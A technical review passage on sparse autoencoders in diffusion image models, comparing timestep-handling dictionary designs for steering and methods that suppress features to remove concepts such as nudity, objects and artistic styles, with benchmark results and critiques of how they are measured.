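Xu and colleagues tested reuse on a larger scale, with dictionaries from SANA-Sprint, a distilled one-step model. They steered both SANA-Sprint and SANA, its multi-step teacher, using one feature per edit. They ran each of the benchmark's 1,000 cases, such as turning a dress red, with three random seeds. To choose a feature, they matched the requested text with the image patches that most activated each feature. For comparison, they steered with the full activation difference between the source and target prompts, which requires generating the target image first.

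Averaged over 15 dictionaries, a single feature achieved 79% of the reference's gain in SANA-Sprint and 82% in SANA. Using the dictionaries in a multi-step model therefore didn't reduce the gain relative to the reference. However, Xu and colleagues kept the best strength for each case, which inflates the gains of all methods, and they didn't train a dictionary on SANA itself to see whether it would do better. Like the edits in SDXL, the result suggests that the effect is stable but provides little evidence about whether the same features fire.

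### Switching the class in a diffusion transformer

Yeung and colleagues compared ReSAE with a timestep-conditioned dictionary only in DiT-XL/2, Peebles and Xie's large transformer that generates images from a class label. They based the timestep-conditioned dictionary on TIDE and gave it 13,248 features, with 10 active at each of five timesteps. ReSAE had 2,880 features, with 50 active per trajectory. Both autoencoders had 33.2 million weights. Huang and colleagues' TIDE dictionaries appear to have much denser codes, so this comparison tests TIDE's way of using the timestep more than TIDE as they trained it.

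The two designs reconstructed activations about equally well. ReSAE explained 59% of the variance in raw activations, and the TIDE-style dictionary explained 57%. On the measure closest to how the TIDE-style dictionary was trained, ReSAE explained 52% and the TIDE-style dictionary 55%. ReSAE's small lead on raw activations depended on using one linear map for all patches. With a separate map for each patch, as in the Stable Diffusion experiments, it explained only 51%.

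For the class-switch test, they generated images for 500 pairs of classes and switched the label from one class to the other at timestep 720, 480 or 240. A classifier again had to identify the switch step from the code difference, and chance accuracy was one third. They had chosen the five-feature comparison as the main one in advance. They also repeated the test after scaling every code difference to the same length, to remove differences in overall size.

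| Input to the classifier | ReSAE | TIDE-style dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Five features | 0.622 | 0.541 |
| Five features, size removed | 0.605 | 0.627 |
| All features | 0.802 | 0.509 |
| All features, size removed | 0.805 | 0.536 |
| Size only | 0.854 | 0.901 |

ReSAE does best in the main comparison, but its lead disappears once the size of the change is removed. The TIDE-style dictionary then scores 0.022 higher, which is within the margin of error. With all features, ReSAE keeps a large lead even without the size. The number of inputs may contribute to this, because if the classifier received the TIDE-style codes from all five timesteps, it had 66,240 inputs and only 1,500 examples.

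The size of the code difference alone gives a better answer than any set of features. For the TIDE-style dictionary, this is because a switch at timestep 720 affects the codes at four of the five kept timesteps, while a switch at 240 affects only two, so the total change shows roughly how many timesteps came after the switch. The dictionary's low scores with features therefore mean that the classifier failed to extract timing information that the code contains.

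### Which design for which purpose

The table compares the designs at their default settings. "Onset" is the accuracy with five features, and the figure in brackets is the accuracy with all features. The last column gives the number of weights in the autoencoders for one layer.

| Design | Same features at every timestep | Direction can vary | Onset | Explained variance, raw / remainders | Weights |
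|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-step, reused | Yes | No | | | One dictionary, one step of data |
| Per-timestep (on remainders) | No, needs matching | Yes | 0.42 (0.63) | 0.440 / 0.333 | 10 million |
| Pooled | Yes | No | 0.32 (0.35) | 0.526 / 0.202 | 10 million |
| Timestep-conditioned* | Yes | Hardly or not at all | 0.54 (0.51) | 0.57 / 0.34 | 33 million |
| Raw trajectory | Yes | Yes | 0.33 (0.31) | 0.581 / 0.185 | 59 million |
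| ReSAE | Yes | Yes | 0.40 (0.45) | 0.467 / 0.311 | 59 million, plus 524 million in linear maps |

(*These figures come from the DiT-XL/2 test, where chance is 0.33, and aren't comparable with the other rows.)

A single-step dictionary from a distilled model is a good first choice for steering a whole run because it takes the least compute, and experiments so far haven't shown that more complicated designs steer better. Per-timestep dictionaries suit studying one noise level closely, since their features don't have to work at any other level.

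Following a feature while the image is still forming requires a pooled or timestep-conditioned dictionary, because a trajectory dictionary can't produce a code until the run is over. ReSAE is most useful for finding the stage at which something entered in a finished run. If timing doesn't matter, the raw trajectory dictionary summarizes the activations better with the same number of active features.

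These recommendations rest mostly on one layer of one model and on tests by a group that proposed one of the designs. In an independent comparison, every design would have to be tuned with equal care, matched by number of weights as well as active features, and trained several times. Yeung and colleagues' intervals cover variation between prompt pairs, and the earlier version of their paper used a single training seed for all autoencoders. Paulo and Belrose's results on language models suggest that another seed could produce a noticeably different dictionary.

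The comparison also needs images from several seeds, because the features that Lei and Yao selected for a concept depended on the starting noise. This dependence was much stronger with their shared dictionary than with the single-step dictionaries on SDXL Turbo, where the selected features had an overlap of 0.737 between seeds. A design that covers more steps may therefore need more images to select features reliably.

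For steering, the benchmark from Xu and colleagues is a better template than 296 pairs edited with complete codes, because it has more cases and limits each edit to one feature. It would need a fixed rule for choosing the strength, a random direction as a control, and human judges who don't know which method made which image. *DifFRACT* hid the method from its judges in ten of its intervention experiments, and where three annotators labeled the same images, they agreed well.

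None of these experiments isolates the effect of letting a feature's direction change during the run, which is what a trajectory dictionary is supposed to add. This would be easy to test with an existing ReSAE dictionary. One could steer with a feature's changing direction, then repeat the edit with its average direction at every step, at equal distortion. If the results were the same, the changing directions would be unnecessary for steering, even if they helped to explain how the network represents the concept.

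## Removing concepts by suppressing features

Text-to-image models can generate pornography, copyrighted characters and imitations of living artists' work, and retraining a model on cleaned data is expensive. With a sparse autoencoder, researchers can instead look for the features that represent an unwanted concept and suppress them while the model runs. If the feature that represents a concept changes as the noise level falls, suppressing only the first feature will leave the concept in the image.

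### Scoring features at each timestep

In SAeUron, Cywiński and Deja avoid relying on stability by choosing features anew at every timestep. Let $\mu^+_i(t)$ be the average strength of feature $i$ at timestep $t$ on prompts with the concept, and $\mu^-_i(t)$ its average strength on prompts without it. The feature's score is

$$\text{score}_i(t) = \frac{\mu^+_i(t)}{\sum_j \mu^+_j(t)} - \frac{\mu^-_i(t)}{\sum_j \mu^-_j(t)} .$$

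Suppose we want to remove horses, and at one timestep the average strengths of all features add up to 40 on prompts with horses and 50 on prompts without them. (These numbers are invented.)

| Feature | Average with horses | Average without | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Horse" | 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.020 − 0.001 = 0.019 |
| "Grass" | 2.0 | 2.3 | 0.050 − 0.046 = 0.004 |

The grass feature is stronger in horse pictures than the horse feature is, but it is about as strong in other pictures, so its score is low. SAeUron keeps only the very highest-ranked features.

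During generation, the method encodes each activation and changes the strength $z_i$ of a selected feature wherever it exceeds the feature's overall average at that timestep:

$$z_i \;\to\; \gamma\,\mu^+_i(t)\,z_i .$$

The multiplier $\gamma$ is negative. Cywiński and Deja used −1 for every style but tuned it separately for each object, from −1 for flames and jellyfish to −30 for cats and frogs. For horses it was −20, so if the horse feature had a strength of 3 in a patch, its new strength there would be −20 × 0.8 × 3 = −48. The decoder then turns the altered code back into an activation, and the method adds back the part the autoencoder failed to reconstruct.

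Cywiński and Deja call the factor $\mu^+_i(t)$ a normalization, but the formula multiplies by it instead of dividing. Features that are typically strong therefore get a larger multiplier as well as a larger starting value.

In SAeUron, the selected features, the threshold for changing them and the size of the change all depend on the timestep. Only $\gamma$ and the cutoff percentile stay fixed, so the method's success isn't evidence that features are stable across timesteps. Cywiński and Deja don't report how often the selected features change during a run, which would be a simple measure of stability. They found that the cutoff score fell as generation progressed, and they take this to mean that more features are specific to the concept early on. This may reflect the prompt's strong influence on cross-attention during the first steps.

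The method edits both guidance passes, although its training data came only from the prompted one. When a feature is equally strong in both passes, guidance doesn't amplify the change, which may be one reason some objects need such large multipliers.

### Results on UnlearnCanvas

Each test prompt in UnlearnCanvas names one object and one style. After a method is used to remove a concept, image classifiers check whether that concept is gone and whether the others are still recognizable. The table compares SAeUron with three methods that change the diffusion model's weights. ESD fine-tunes the model to steer away from the concept, SalUn fine-tunes only the weights that matter most for it, and UCE computes new cross-attention weights directly. The SAeUron figures are from the first version of its paper, and the other figures are from the benchmark's creators.

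| Method | Style removed | Other styles kept | Objects kept | Object removed | Other objects kept | Styles kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAeUron | 96.8% | 98.7% | 98.1% | 84.2% | 90.1% | 76.8% |
| ESD | 98.6% | 81.0% | 94.0% | 92.2% | 55.8% | 44.2% |
| SalUn | 86.3% | 90.4% | 95.1% | 86.9% | 96.4% | 99.6% |
| UCE | 98.4% | 60.2% | 47.7% | 94.3% | 39.4% | 34.7% |

SAeUron had the highest average for styles among ten methods, at 97.9%, followed by ESD at 91.2%. For objects it came second with 83.7%, behind SalUn's 94.3%. Its main side effect was that when it removed an object, the classifier recognized the requested style in only about three quarters of the images.

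The removal scores count an image as a success if the classifier doesn't recognize the unwanted object, even if the picture is ruined. A classifier that guessed at random among 20 objects would be wrong 95% of the time, so a method that turned every horse into a gray blur would score very well.

SAeUron slows down generation by about 10%. It needed 2.8 gigabytes of memory, compared with 30.8 for SalUn. One dictionary can remove many concepts, whereas fine-tuning methods train a new model for each. But the dictionary must have learned the concept first. When Cywiński and Deja trained a dictionary on only half of the styles, it removed those styles 99.8% of the time but the other styles only 51.0% of the time.

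### One concept spread over several features

*SAEmnesia* (Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues, 2025) attributes SAeUron's weaker results on objects to feature splitting. If five features together represent a horse, suppressing only the top one or two does not fully remove it. *SAEmnesia* therefore trains the dictionary to use a single feature for each concept.

They start from an ordinary pooled dictionary and assign each of the benchmark's 70 objects and styles to the feature with the highest score. Training then continues with an additional loss for every concept present in an image,

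$$-\log \sigma(v), \qquad \sigma(v) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-v}},$$

where $v$ is the assigned feature's score before TopK. A score of 0 adds 0.69 to the loss, and a score of 3 adds only 0.05. A second term discourages object features from firing together with style features, and a third keeps overall strengths low.

The labels come from the prompts, so every activation from a horse picture is labeled "horse" at every timestep, including activations from patches of sky. The extra loss trains the horse feature to fire throughout the run, so any stability it shows is partly a result of this training rather than a property of the diffusion model.

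In SAeUron's original dictionary, the top features for buildings and rabbits covered only parts of the objects and fired inconsistently across timesteps. After the additional training, a single feature covered each object more completely and consistently. For flowers, the highest score rose from 0.017 to 0.040. These examples suggest that pooling all timesteps doesn't by itself produce a single feature for each concept that persists across timesteps.

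Cassano and colleagues reran SAeUron from its public checkpoints and compared the two methods on objects.

| Method | Object removed | Other objects kept | Styles kept | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAeUron | 87.2% | 85.6% | 74.1% | 82.3% |
| SAEmnesia | 94.7% | 91.4% | 88.5% | 91.5% |

SAEmnesia is also easier to tune. For each object, SAeUron's search covered seven multipliers and 30 possible numbers of features, or 210 combinations. SAEmnesia uses one feature per concept, so its search covers only the seven multipliers.

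SAEmnesia's advantage over SAeUron grows when several objects are removed. After nine removals, its removal accuracy was 92.4%, compared with 64% for SAeUron. But classifiers recognized the remaining concepts only 60.9% of the time (48.4% for SAeUron), so the removals did considerable damage to them. Similar objects, such as cats and dogs, also interfere with each other, because the training separates objects from styles but not from other objects.

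Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangled Sparse Representations for Concept-Separated Diffusion Unlearning*, let a concept use several features but train different concepts to have different codes. Their method, SAEParate, first combines the codes from all positions into one vector per image, giving more weight to the positions that attend most to the concept's word in the prompt. This reduces the problem of labeling sky as "horse". With $u_i$ for the resulting vector of image $i$, scaled to length 1, training adds the loss

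$$-\frac{1}{|P(i)|}\sum_{j\in P(i)} \log \frac{\exp(u_i\cdot u_j/\tau)}{\sum_{k\neq i}\exp(u_i\cdot u_k/\tau)} .$$

$P(i)$ contains the other samples of the same concept, and the constant $\tau$ sets how strongly differences in similarity affect the loss. Suppose a horse sample has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with another horse and 0.6 with a dog, and $\tau = 0.1$. The fraction is $e^8/(e^8+e^6) = 0.88$ and the loss is 0.13. If the similarity with the dog falls to 0.2, the loss drops to 0.002.

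For each sample, SAEParate's training batch includes another sample of the same concept from a neighbouring timestep. The loss therefore encourages similar patterns of features for a concept as the noise level changes, whereas SAEmnesia makes a single feature represent the concept throughout denoising.

SAEParate averaged 95.1% on objects and 99.0% on styles. Its advantage was greatest when the target was a combination, such as dogs in a cartoon style, and the model had to keep drawing dogs in other styles and other subjects as cartoons. It averaged 94.5% in this test, compared with 65.7% for SalUn, 56.9% for SAeUron and 51.6% for an adapted version of SAEmnesia.

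SAEParate also adds a hidden layer to the encoder. Kim and colleagues tested the two changes separately on a subset of the benchmark. The last column gives the similarity between the average codes of different concepts, so lower values mean better separation.

| Version | Object removed | Average of all three scores | Similarity between concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary autoencoder | 58.1% | 84.1% | 0.73 |
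| With the new loss only | 83.8% | 90.2% | 0.71 |
| With the hidden layer only | 47.6% | 80.6% | 0.64 |
| With both | 95.6% | 95.2% | 0.06 |

The new loss by itself raised removal by more than 25 percentage points but barely changed the similarity between concepts, so separating the average codes can't fully explain the improvement.

Published figures for SAeUron also vary enough to affect these comparisons. Kim and colleagues report an average of 90.0% for objects, about six points higher than the original paper and almost eight points higher than the rerun for SAEmnesia. Most of the difference comes from the share of styles kept, which is 95.6%, while the share of objects removed is lower, at 78.8%, a pattern that gentler suppression would produce. SAEmnesia's lead over SAeUron on objects could therefore be nine points or less than two, depending on which SAeUron figure is used.

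### Activations outside the normal range

Suppression can spoil the image even when it removes the object. In the horse example, the feature's strength went from 3 to −48, although an autoencoder of this kind doesn't normally produce negative strengths. The decoder therefore shifts the activation far away from the horse direction, and the following layers receive an activation unlike any in their training.

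In *Look But Don't Touch with Sparse Autoencoders for Unlearning in Diffusion Models*, Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens by comparing activations before and after suppression at the patches where the features detected the object. They tested SAeUron, SAEmnesia, G-SAE (another supervised autoencoder, which they adapted from language models) and the single-step dictionary for SDXL Turbo. With the median multiplier, between 19% and 84% of the values fell outside the original range. Activations in Stable Diffusion normally have a length of around 100, but after suppression some reached 1,000.

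They propose using the features only to find the object. At each timestep, their method marks every position where a selected feature exceeds its average, along with the neighbouring positions. It replaces each marked activation with one from a randomly chosen unmarked position in the same image, layer and timestep, and has no multiplier to tune. The table compares the two approaches. Qwen2-VL, a model that answers questions about images, judged whether each picture contained artifacts.

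| Dictionary | Values out of range, suppression | Artifacts, suppression | Artifacts, replacement | Object removed, suppression | Object removed, replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAeUron | 27.6% | 57.0% | 16.3% | 87.2% | 85.4% |
| SAEmnesia | 28.0% | 49.8% | 15.5% | 94.7% | 91.4% |
| G-SAE | 18.8% | 43.1% | 22.5% | 78.1% | 94.0% |
| SDXL Turbo | 83.7% | 61.0% | 8.0% | 13.9% | 14.4% |

Without any removal, the artifact rates were 2% for Stable Diffusion and 1% for SDXL Turbo. About half of SAeUron's and SAEmnesia's images had visible defects, which the benchmark's scores don't measure. Replacement also preserved styles better with these two dictionaries, raising the share recognized from 74.1% to 86.6% for SAeUron and from 88.5% to 98.0% for SAEmnesia.

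People noticed more damage from suppression than Qwen2-VL detected. On a sample of 150 images, the majority of 18 annotators found artifacts in 90.7% of SAEmnesia's images and 10.0% of those made with replacement, compared with 39.5% and 14.0% for Qwen2-VL. In a second study, participants compared the two methods 1,183 times. They preferred replacement in 885 comparisons and suppression in 42, and rated both images as bad in 231.

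Suppression works only if the selected feature fires on the object and subtracting its direction has the intended effect at that noise level. Replacement requires only that the feature fire in the right places, so its success is evidence only that features fire consistently across noise levels. This evidence is limited because SAeUron can select different features at each timestep. The detected patches were scattered while the image was noisy and later concentrated on the object.

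When Cassano and colleagues replaced only the patches where SAeUron's features fired, they removed the object 49.1% of the time. Replacing the neighbouring patches as well raised this to 85.4%, apparently because the activations around an object contain enough information for the model to restore it. Replacing them also reduced the share of styles kept from 98.0% to 86.6%.

Activations may still be abnormal in some ways after replacement. The model produced each vector itself, but a vector may end up next to others that it would never normally appear with. With replacement, pictures of dogs still had artifacts 52.9% of the time, only slightly less than with suppression (56.9%). For birds, the rate fell from 98.0% with suppression to 3.9% with replacement.

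In SDXL Turbo, neither approach removed much, and the classifier still recognized about 86% of the objects. The researchers edited block up.0.1, which was probably the wrong place to test object removal because Surkov and colleagues had linked it to light, color and texture rather than to objects.

### One selection for the whole run

Lei and Yao use nearly the same score as SAeUron but average it over timesteps. They first exclude features that fire more than 90% of the time on ordinary prompts. Then they select the ten highest-scoring features for each of the four blocks in SharedSAE and use them throughout the run.

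Averaging scores over the whole run favors features that stay relevant throughout. If one feature scores 0.019 in the first half and zero in the second, and another does the reverse, both average 0.0095 and rank below a feature with a constant score of 0.010. All three can still make a list of ten. Lei and Yao subtract each feature in proportion to its current strength, so a feature that isn't firing at some step changes nothing there. A fixed list can therefore cover a concept that moves between features, provided the list is long enough. However, a feature could represent horses early in the run and something harmless later, and the method would then suppress both.

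Although the features stay the same, the amount subtracted varies. At block $b$ and timestep $t$, the edit removes a multiple of

$$\sum_{j} z_j\, g_j\, w_j(b,t)\, D_j ,$$

where $z_j$ is the feature's strength and $D_j$ its direction. The weight $g_j$ falls from 1 for the top-ranked feature to 0.1 for the tenth, and $w_j(b,t)$ comes from the part of the autoencoder that takes in the timestep. The multiple is 5 for nudity and 10 for other concepts. A limit on the size of the change at each step should help to keep activations closer to their normal range.

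Lei and Yao tested nudity removal on I2P, a collection of 4,703 prompts that tend to produce inappropriate images without asking for them directly. A detector found exposed body parts in 139 of SDXL's images. After suppression, it flagged only one of these, because of a visible foot. On a separate set of 142 prompts from the same collection, the number of flagged images fell from 59 to 1, compared with 16 for the best other method. The detector had already flagged all 139 images before suppression, so they don't show how much the method changes harmless pictures.

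Styles were harder to remove. Lei and Yao tried five, including cyberpunk, watercolor and the style of Van Gogh, and even suppressing 50 features per block only weakened them. This may be partly because the method excludes common features. A style affects the whole image, so its features tend to fire widely.

SAeUron, by contrast, removed styles more easily than objects. This may be partly because Cywiński and Deja trained its style dictionary on the benchmark's own styles and on a block that strongly affects style, while SharedSAE learned from general image captions.

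When Lei and Yao removed a horse or a motorcycle, the model sometimes drew a person with a similar outline in its place. They attribute this to the layout being fixed early. But they suppressed the features from the first step, so the horse features can't be the only source of the outline. Other features may indicate that something large belongs there without specifying what. The starting noise could also contribute, since Tinaz and colleagues could predict a rough layout from the unprompted pass at the first step.

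Removing a green truck left its color in the image, where it spread into the background. A feature can also belong to several concepts. One feature is among the top ten for cats, dogs and horses and fires on the body of each animal, so suppressing it to remove horses could also affect cats and dogs.

Lei and Yao also repeated the horse removal with a version of SharedSAE that doesn't receive the timestep. This version suppressed the horse more strongly but left a conspicuous artifact. Leaving out the timestep probably changes both what the dictionary learns and how strongly the method intervenes at each step, because the weights $w_j(b,t)$ also come from the timestep input. The comparison therefore doesn't show that the timestep makes the features better. The result also comes from a single picture, and in the same test with a train, both versions removed the object.

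*PEAK* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) favors lasting features more strongly. It multiplies a feature's average strength over the run by the share of timesteps at which the feature ranks among the strongest. A feature that fires with strength $s$ at every step can score $s \times 1 = s$, while one that fires equally strongly for only half the run can score $\tfrac{s}{2} \times \tfrac{1}{2} = \tfrac{s}{4}$. The method selects a feature for removal if it scores high on prompts with the concept but not on matching prompts without it.

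This selection rule would miss a concept that different short-lived features represent at different timesteps. For nudity, the selected features distinguished the two kinds of prompt with an average score above 0.8 at every timestep (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation). This is good evidence that these features fire consistently, but the rule favored such features to begin with.

PEAK then fine-tunes the diffusion model, so the autoencoder isn't needed during generation. This matters for openly available models, whose users could simply detach an autoencoder. With $F$ for the selected features, training minimizes

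$$\operatorname*{mean}_{f\in F}\, z_f^2 \;+\; \lambda \operatorname*{mean}_{f\notin F}\,\bigl(z_f - z_f^{\text{orig}}\bigr)^2 .$$

The first term reduces the selected features to zero, and the second keeps all other features close to their values in the original model. Without the second term, image quality deteriorated severely. Jiang and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.02. Each training example starts from an image that the original model has partly denoised for a random number of steps, so the fine-tuning covers different noise levels.

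On I2P, PEAK reduced the number of exposed body parts from 582 to 6, tying for the lowest count among ten methods. Its images for ordinary captions matched the text almost as well as the original model's (CLIP score 26.46 versus 26.63). Jiang and colleagues also removed the cartoon dog Snoopy and the style of Van Gogh. The classifier recognized Snoopy in 94.8% of images before removal and in none afterwards, while accuracy on other concepts rose from 94.2% to 94.8%. For Van Gogh, recognition fell from 95.0% to 13.7%, so again some of the style remained.

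In a separate test, setting the six nudity features to zero during generation, without changing the model's weights, reduced total detections of three kinds of body part from 530 to 7. Large negative multipliers therefore aren't always necessary, at least when the selected features capture most of the concept.

We can't tell from PEAK's results whether a fixed selection is better than SAeUron's changing one, because fine-tuning also changes the model. The missing test is to suppress the same concept with the same dictionary and multiplier, once with features selected at each timestep and once with a fixed list. If the fixed list did equally well, there would be no need to select features separately at each timestep, even if their strengths changed a lot.

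### Editing the prompt instead

In *Concept Steerers*, Kim and Ghadiyaram (2025) train a sparse autoencoder on the text encoder instead of the denoising network. The text encoder processes the prompt once, before generation begins, and its output stays the same for the entire run, so the features do not change between timesteps.

To remove a concept, they encode a short description of it, such as a list of words for nudity, and add the result to the prompt's representation with a negative weight:

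$$x_{\text{steered}} = x + W_{\text{dec}}\bigl(\lambda\, z(x_C)\bigr), \qquad \lambda < 0 .$$

Here $x$ is the user's prompt, $x_C$ is the description and $z(x_C)$ is its code. The added term doesn't depend on the user's prompt, so the method changes every prompt in the same way, even one unrelated to the concept. SAeUron, in contrast, acts only where the unwanted feature is strong. Adding the term had a modest effect on ordinary images, raising FID from 16.7 to 18.7 and lowering the CLIP score from 31.3 to 30.8.

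The share of I2P prompts that led to nudity fell from 17.8% to 0.36%, the lowest among the 14 removal methods compared. However, Kim and Ghadiyaram had trained the autoencoder on these same prompts. They also applied the approach to SDXL Turbo and Flux, and one autoencoder can be used with any image model that has the same text encoder.

Applying the same edit to the prompt at every step affects the picture most in the early steps, when the text matters most. The edit also can't target one part of the picture. Jiang and colleagues object that editing the text only breaks the link between words and images, so the model can still draw the concept.

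Researchers have tested nearly all of these methods on nudity, but they used different models and ways of counting.

| Method | Model | What they counted | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAeUron | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Exposed body parts | 743 | 18 |
| SAeUron with patch replacement | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Exposed body parts | 743 | 21 |
| SAEmnesia | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Exposed body parts | 743 | 9 |
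| PEAK | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Exposed body parts | 582 | 6 |
| SharedSAE | SDXL | Images with detections, 142 prompts | 59 | 1 |
| Concept Steerers | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Share of prompts leading to nudity | 17.8% | 0.36% |

All six methods remove more than 95% of nudity detections, whether they select features at each timestep, use one selection for the whole run or edit only the text. Nudity is therefore a poor test of which design is best. The harder cases are objects that resemble each other, combinations of object and style, and removals that must leave a clean picture. In tests with adversarial prompts, the modified models usually produce the removed concept much less often than the unmodified model, but removal is rarely complete.
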